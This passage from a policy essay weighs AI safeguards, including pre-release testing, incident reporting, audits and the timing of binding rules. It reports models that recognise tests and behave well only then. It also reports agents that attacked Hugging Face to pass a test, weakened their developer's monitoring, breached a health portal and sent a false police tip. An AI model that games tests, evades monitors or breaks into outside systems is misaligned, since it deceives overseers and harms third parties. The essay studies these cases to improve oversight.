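Now suppose that 70% of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. The share of dangerous models that pass rises from 10% to 73%, and the chance becomes

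(0.1 × 0.73) / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9) ≈ 7.5%

A pass that should have cut the risk to about a ninth of its original level cuts it by only a quarter.

AI models already often recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 records from tests and ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart much better than chance but less well than people did. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee.

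This also makes it hard to tell whether other safeguards work. Schoen and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as hiding relevant information from their users (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). In tests, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, OpenAI's o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models more likely to remark that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

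A model can behave badly even when it recognises that it is being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents recognised that they were in a test and attacked Hugging Face in order to pass it. A law that requires developers to test dangerous capabilities should therefore also require them to contain the test. Regulators can rely on a failed test much more than on a passed one, since a model that breaks out under observation has shown that it can.

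### Do incident reports prevent accidents?

The usual model for incident reporting is aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misread the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. In 1976 the US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes accounts of what happened. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty.

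Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, navigation, cockpit warnings and training also improved, and no experiment has isolated the effect of reporting. The case for reporting in AI therefore rests on an analogy with aviation. The analogy is sensible because AI developers use methods similar to one another's and can suffer similar failures.

Reporting systems can miss most of the harm they are meant to record, as they have in US hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' medical records in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The reports covered about 14% of the cases in which care had harmed a Medicare patient. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report.

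Under-reporting also distorts comparisons. If one company has 20 incidents and reports 90% of them, it files 18 reports. A company with 100 incidents that reports 10% files only 10 and looks safer. A regulator that punished companies for filing many reports would encourage under-reporting.

A report also has to lead to action. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that developers have much better tools for discovering risks than for making sure someone responds. Aviation has had the same problem. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second plane crashed in March 2019.

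Manheim and Homewood classify accident and near-miss reporting as something that happens after the event. That is often soon enough for systematic error, since a report about the first hundred incorrect debts could prevent the next hundred thousand. But a report on a catastrophe that nobody survives or can reverse would come too late, so reporting can reduce that risk only if it covers near misses.

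### What has California's first year of reporting shown?

SB 53's reporting duty began in January 2026, but the state won't publish any totals until 2027, so the public cannot yet see how many reports developers have filed. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may see the reports themselves, possibly with parts removed.

The most important evidence so far concerns incidents that fell outside California's reporting law, SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).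 The notices covered cases where a model had got past an organisation's security, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. Most such cases would fall outside SB 53 unless someone died or was hurt. Hospital staff failed to report harm because they didn't recognise it as reportable, whereas SB 53 itself excludes much of the harm from reporting.

Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to report few details. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the cause or the agents' logs. Because the state will publish only totals, other developers won't learn how the failure happened. The TWA crash showed why that information needs to be shared. California could follow NASA and publish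 accounts of incidents without names, after the developer has closed any security hole.

OpenAI has suggested a wider trigger. Constantin reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and expose confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police or the agents that weakened OpenAI's own monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, adds that the new safeguards have been costly for OpenAI and that such a rule could hold back smaller rivals. That is a reason to examine the wording closely, but the law has a gap whatever OpenAI's motive is. In November, the Governor of California also recommended wider incident reporting.

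The law's publication duties have been more useful to outsiders. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation remains unproven, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had made a public commitment that could be compared with its conduct.

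### Who pays the auditor?

The best experiment on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) changed this arrangement for a random selection of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

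Smoke is much easier to measure than an AI model's behaviour, but the experiment tested the relationship between auditor and client, which is the part most likely to apply to AI. It also suggests that evaluations would be more reliable if a regulator collected the fees and assigned the evaluators, rather than letting companies pay their own evaluators, as Anthropic's draft law would.

Audits have also reduced systematic error in AI. An earlier study published the error rates of facial analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products and found that all three had improved. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell the most, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The companies weren't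 randomly assigned to be audited, but the difference is large, and it came from publicity alone.

A legal duty to audit can achieve much less if companies decide whether it applies to them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, found only 18 published bias audits among 391 employers. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, but outsiders had no way to tell.

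California's new audit laws may have a similar weakness. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to be audited. The state has until May 2027 to set criteria for the verification organisations in SB 813, and the register of auditors under AB 1405 starts in 2029, so it will be some time before there are results to evaluate.

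Auditors of frontier models also depend on their clients for access. Outsiders often see less of a model than a company's own testers do, so Mehta suggests giving their testing hours less weight. An hour with only ordinary access would count as a fifth of an hour with full access, although Mehta describes these weights as placeholders. Access can depend on individual employees too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, an allegation they dispute. Duball reports that one of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face attack. A legal right of access would make auditors less dependent on a single contact.

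METR and Redwood's investigation revealed a great deal about why the agents attacked, but it took place after the attack. Nobody has measured whether regular audits make such an attack less likely.

### What do experts expect to work?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Incident reporting got the most support, with 70–91% agreeing that it would effectively reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. Risk assessments before release got 70–86% and outside audits before release 62–87%. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

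The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It covered critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination, but not loss of control, so it never tested the claim that matters most here. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators supervised it. These conditions failed in the hospitals, in Gujarat and in New York. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry.

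The late-2025 survey by Saeri and colleagues covered misalignment, but it can't rank particular safeguards. More recent experiments measure safeguards' effects directly. OpenAI found far fewer break-out attempts under ordinary ChatGPT settings, and Vaid found that an AI reviewer did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. Both studies tested technical measures, but the laws mostly require procedures, such as audits, which reduce the risk of loss of control only if they lead companies to adopt technical measures that work.

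| Safeguard | Evidence on systematic error | Evidence on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Measured, and often poor, though better design helps | Little direct evidence, and agents can act too fast for people to follow |
| Testing before release | Good when testers know the right answers and check each group | A failure is informative, but a pass is weak evidence |
| Incident reporting | Mostly an analogy with aviation and medicine | The same analogy, plus a first year in which California's law missed the main case |
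| Independent audit | Measured improvements in facial analysis, and a randomised trial in pollution control | Useful investigations, but no measured reduction in risk |

### What follows if the safeguards are weak?

Opponents of regulation can cite this evidence to argue that the law would impose costs for little benefit, while supporters of strict rules can cite it to argue that no one should release a system that people cannot oversee. Either conclusion can be right, depending on how much harm the system would do.

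In this invented example, a system brings benefits of $100 million a year. Two safeguards each cost $10 million a year, but the weak one prevents 10% of the harm and the strong one prevents 80%. The table shows the benefit left after subtracting the harm and the cost of the safeguard.

| Policy | If the expected harm is $40 million a year | If the expected harm is $300 million a year |
|---|---|---|
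| No rule | $60 million | −$200 million |
| Weak safeguard | $54 million | −$180 million |
| Strong safeguard | $82 million | $30 million |
| Ban | $0 | $0 |

If only the weak safeguard exists, requiring it is never the best choice. It is better to have no rule for the less harmful system and to ban the more harmful one. If the strong safeguard exists, requiring it is the best choice for both systems. Improving a safeguard can therefore be worth more than arguing about whether to mandate a weak one. Several improvements are fairly cheap, such as having a regulator assign the auditors or planting errors to test reviewers.

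For systematic error, officials can often estimate the harm and restrict only the part of a system that fails. If a benefits agency's model makes mistakes about people with irregular earnings, the agency could send those people to a caseworker and keep using the model for people on steady pay. For catastrophic loss of control, nobody knows how large the risk is, so evidence that safeguards are weak can't settle whether they should be mandatory.

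## Is it too early for binding rules?

A legislator can accept that AI agents might escape human control and that faulty systems already harm people, yet still think that rules written now would be wrong, expensive or hard to undo. Stronger evidence of danger would answer the separate objection that the risk is speculative, but it wouldn't show what the law should require.

### Two dilemmas about timing

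David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923, and scientists took decades to establish how much harm low levels of lead could do. By the 1970s, when US regulators began to phase out the fuel, carmakers and refineries had relied on it for half a century. The final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

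Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI. The systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become fixed, but in the evidence dilemma the law can become fixed too, because companies build their procedures around it and legislators move on to other subjects.

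Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That doesn't automatically favour waiting, since a delay can also be hard to reverse.

The dilemma is much less acute for systematic error than for loss of control. Governments have known since at least 2019 how a faulty benefits formula harms people, and they know which checks were missing. But most of the evidence about AI agents breaking out of test environments dates from 2026.

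### Would early rules aim at the wrong target?

*Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, uses a phrase from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, "Ready! Fire! Aim!", to describe rules made before anyone understands the problem. It says regulators should first show that a problem exists and is more than a few anecdotes, then define the result they want, list the alternatives and rank them.

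One of its examples is a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. A rule that made auditors correct each mistake would not fix the cause, which may be unrepresentative training data. Individual appeals in Robodebt also failed to fix the cause of the errors.

California's SB 53 is a more recent example. Its drafters had almost no real incidents to learn from in 2025, and they defined a reportable incident so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the definition. This partly supports the objection, but California can now amend the definition in a law already in force, whereas a state without such a law would also have to create the reporting office, duties and penalties.

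### What would compliance cost, and who could afford it?

The best-known cost figures concern high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. They are 2021 estimates, made before the law was final, and they come from organisations with a stake in the argument. The European Commission, which had proposed the law, published the lowest. A study that the think tank CEPS helped to write for the Commission estimated the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a provider needs. The highest figures are in Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

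| Who produced the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Meeting the duties for one system worth about €170,000 | €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance |
| CEPS and partners | Setting up a quality management system from nothing | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,000 a year |
| Center for Data Innovation | A small business that deploys a high-risk system | Up to €400,000 |
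| Center for Data Innovation | The whole EU economy over five years | €31 billion |

The Commission's figures add up to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Much of the gap between its estimate and Mueller's comes from the quality management system, which many established companies already have. CEPS researchers objected that the higher figures were based on treating a company starting from nothing as typical.

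The dispute shows why regulation can favour large companies. A firm that spends €330,000 on compliance procedures for a single €170,000 product spends more than the product is worth, while a firm with 100 such products can spread the same cost across them, at €3,300 each.

Some measured evidence of this effect comes from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites as the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. The sites tended to drop smaller vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

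Frontier laws are less open to this objection because they mostly exempt small developers. Suppose complying with SB 53 took 20 employees and cost $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. The staffing and cost figures are hypothetical, and there seem to be no published measurements of what the law costs. A legislature that wants to answer the objection could require companies to report their compliance costs along with their incidents.

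### Would the United States lose ground to China?

CEI also warns that hasty rules could put America at a disadvantage in the race to develop advanced AI. That risk depends on how long a rule delays developers. Publishing a safety framework doesn't delay a model, but a licence that holds up every release for six months could use up a developer's whole lead, and it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

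In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) list three sets of binding Chinese AI rules from 2022 and 2023, which include duties to register models and label AI-generated content. But in February 2025 they found no Chinese duty to document shutdown procedures or report incidents. An American developer that had to do both would therefore have a burden that its Chinese rivals did not. That burden would be small compared with a licence, and a developer does not help the United States compete if its agents attack other American companies.

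### Is existing law enough?

Every country already has laws on negligence, discrimination, privacy and hacking. CEI distinguishes technologies that are "born captive", because they arise in a field that somebody already regulates, from those "born free". An AI tool for reading X-rays is born captive, so a separate AI law may only duplicate the work of a medical regulator that understands the field better.

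Britain relied on this approach for years. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the government told existing regulators in 2022 to coordinate, act with a light touch and concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones. It had acknowledged the approach's drawbacks a year earlier, including contradictory or overlapping regulation. The approach also leaves nobody responsible for a model before someone puts it to use.

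A law may also not be enforced in time. Robodebt was unlawful the whole time it ran. Criminal law is often hard to apply to loss of control because many offences require intent, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack anyone. California's lawsuit may show how far older civil law extends, but a judgment could take years.

### How much evidence should a new law need?

Five days before Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk (the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines), more transparency, early warning systems, and a blueprint matching possible discoveries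 to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many people calling for "evidence-based" policy at the time were critics of SB 1047.

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025. They accept that evidence is essential but argue that the available evidence is biased towards some risks. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. Past success is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

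Much of the research also depends on the industry it might help to regulate. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had company affiliations that the statement did not disclose. They compare calls for more proof with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. A legislature that waits for proof only companies can supply could wait indefinitely if the companies aren't required to supply it.

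Their solution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, and process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of information can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which will produce that information. They list 15 objectives for process rules, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

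The comparison with tobacco is about motives, but a request for evidence can be right even if it suits the person making it. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of unnecessary registration paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. But their central distinction is useful, and it has largely prevailed. In July 2025 all 17 people behind the 2024 statement, with three new co-authors, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, require major companies to disclose more and protect outside researchers. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and this time they also listed company ties.

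*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose lead writers included Bommasani, had taken a similarly broad view of evidence the month before. It counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. On that view, a legislature needn't wait for a disaster before acting.

The evidence a government receives depends on who supplies it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, distinguishes "issue advocates", who offer evidence that narrows the options to the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who offer evidence that widens the options. A process rule would give both groups better evidence to use.

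After 2026, the two groups disagree mostly about how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a model that escapes its test environment, and neither group gives a threshold.

### Australia's change of course

Australia chose to wait before adopting binding rules, and both sides of the argument can cite its experience. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for general-purpose models and AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing the proposal until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. The commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and thought poorly designed rules might put some of that at risk.

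The government's National AI Plan dropped the guardrails in December 2025 and relied on existing law, with a new AI Safety Institute to watch for gaps. *Keep Australians safe*, a page of the plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists separate reviews of copyright, healthcare and medical device law. By July 2026 ministers were planning national AI Standards, but the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) presents these largely as a way to speed up approvals and protect artists.

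Then in September OpenAI disclosed that its agent had breached the Medicare portal in June. Within weeks the government was considering laws that would require AI companies to report such breaches from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and "strong mandatory safety and security protections". Information Age reports that the regulator could penalise companies that break safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to tell the government quickly about cybersecurity incidents.

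The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one for a new offence when a company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model causes. Existing law had seemed sufficient until an incident tested it, and when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, the prime minister did not answer directly.

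Australia's Parliament still has to pass a law before AI incident reporting becomes mandatory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) nevertheless describes the reporting duty as decided.

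The guardrails proposed in 2024 might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI developed the agent abroad. None of the ten specifically required companies to tell the government about incidents, which was the duty Australia most lacked in the summer of 2026. The delay therefore gave ministers a better idea of what to require. But they learned it only because OpenAI told them about the breach, three months late, and the new duties will start at least two years after the first proposal. A short law in 2024 requiring companies to report incidents would have imposed little burden and let ministers learn this sooner.

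### Should Congress override state laws?

American companies' most practical complaint about timing is that states are acting before Congress. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, and a company that sells software nationally could face dozens of definitions and reporting forms. The problem is worse for everyday decisions such as hiring, where the rules differ much more than they do for frontier models. New York rewrote its frontier-model law to resemble California's.

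Congress could solve this by preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

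On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a compromise, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, with nearly the same thresholds as in California's law. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

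Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum protections into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to loss of control but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry and labour groups too. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

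Steinhauser's test seems the right one. A patchwork of state rules is a good argument for a single standard, but not for having none. Even a good federal standard, though, would prevent states from trying different rules and learning from the results. If Congress had made California's definition of an incident the fixed national standard in 2025, the mistake in it would have applied to the whole country.

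President Trump's position has been hard to predict. Days before the June draft, he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 14 September he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters, 2026). *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

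These statements could all be consistent with a preference for light rules that don't slow companies down. But neither states nor companies can plan around such statements, and a federal standard could take a long time to arrive.

### Leashes instead of guardrails

Some designs try to make early rules less burdensome or easier to correct. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that a fixed rule, like a guardrail on a road, works only if the regulator knows the route, and that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that. For example, a ban on using race in a model may fail because the model can infer race from postcodes. The ban may also stop developers from checking for discrimination.

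Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a dog's leash. Under this approach, the law requires each company to identify its own system's risks, write a plan to control them, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the work. Oversight should be stricter for systems that could do more harm or have caused problems before. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing in the dark.

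This approach has worked elsewhere. They cite reductions in toxic pollution in states that made factories plan to prevent it, and fewer illnesses after juice producers had to write food safety plans. But they warn that companies can treat the paperwork as a formality unless somebody audits it. Lori Bennear's research found that the reductions in pollution lasted only about six years.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are already largely leashes, and they share the main weakness of that approach, which is that the company decides how strict its controls are. Coglianese and Crum accept that fixed rules can accompany a leash where the problem and the remedy are clear. A requirement to test hacking agents in a contained environment would be one such rule.

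### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which limits the damage from a bad rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound rule is worth a net $250 million a year and that legislators could write it with certainty if they waited two years. Acting now gains $500 million if they get the rule right. If they get it wrong, it wastes $200 million a year for as long as it lasts. With *q* as the chance of a bad rule and *W* as the total waste in millions of dollars, acting now is better if

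*q* < 500 / (500 + *W*)

A bad rule that lasts ten years wastes $2 billion, so legislators should act now only if the probability that the rule is bad is below 20%. With a three-year sunset clause, a bad rule wastes at most $600 million, and legislators can act if that probability is as high as 45%.

A sunset clause ends good rules as well as bad ones, though, and a company may put off an expensive safeguard if it expects the duty to lapse. The effect also depends on what expires. In the Great American AI Act draft, the three-year limit applied to preemption, so the states would have regained their powers and Congress would have had a reason to revisit the subject. A clause that ended the safety duties but kept the states blocked would have the opposite effect.

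### Rules that wait for stated evidence

Legislators can also write the strict rule now and specify what would bring it into force. The 2024 blueprint was a version of this idea. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can sometimes agree on what to do if it does. For example, a law could have required incident reports from 2024 and added compulsory outside testing for any developer whose agents entered another organisation's systems without permission. The testing duty would have cost nothing until 2026, when it would have applied without a new debate.

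The trigger has to be something that officials can observe and companies can't easily avoid finding. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that documents about dangers can help an opponent in court. A rule that tightens when a company records a problem gives companies another reason not to look for problems, so compulsory testing and independent access would have to come first. Test results alone would also be an unreliable trigger, because models can detect when they are being tested.

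Triggers based on real incidents are harder to dispute. To avoid acting too late, a legislature could count near misses, such as an agent disabling its monitor, as triggers and accept some false alarms.
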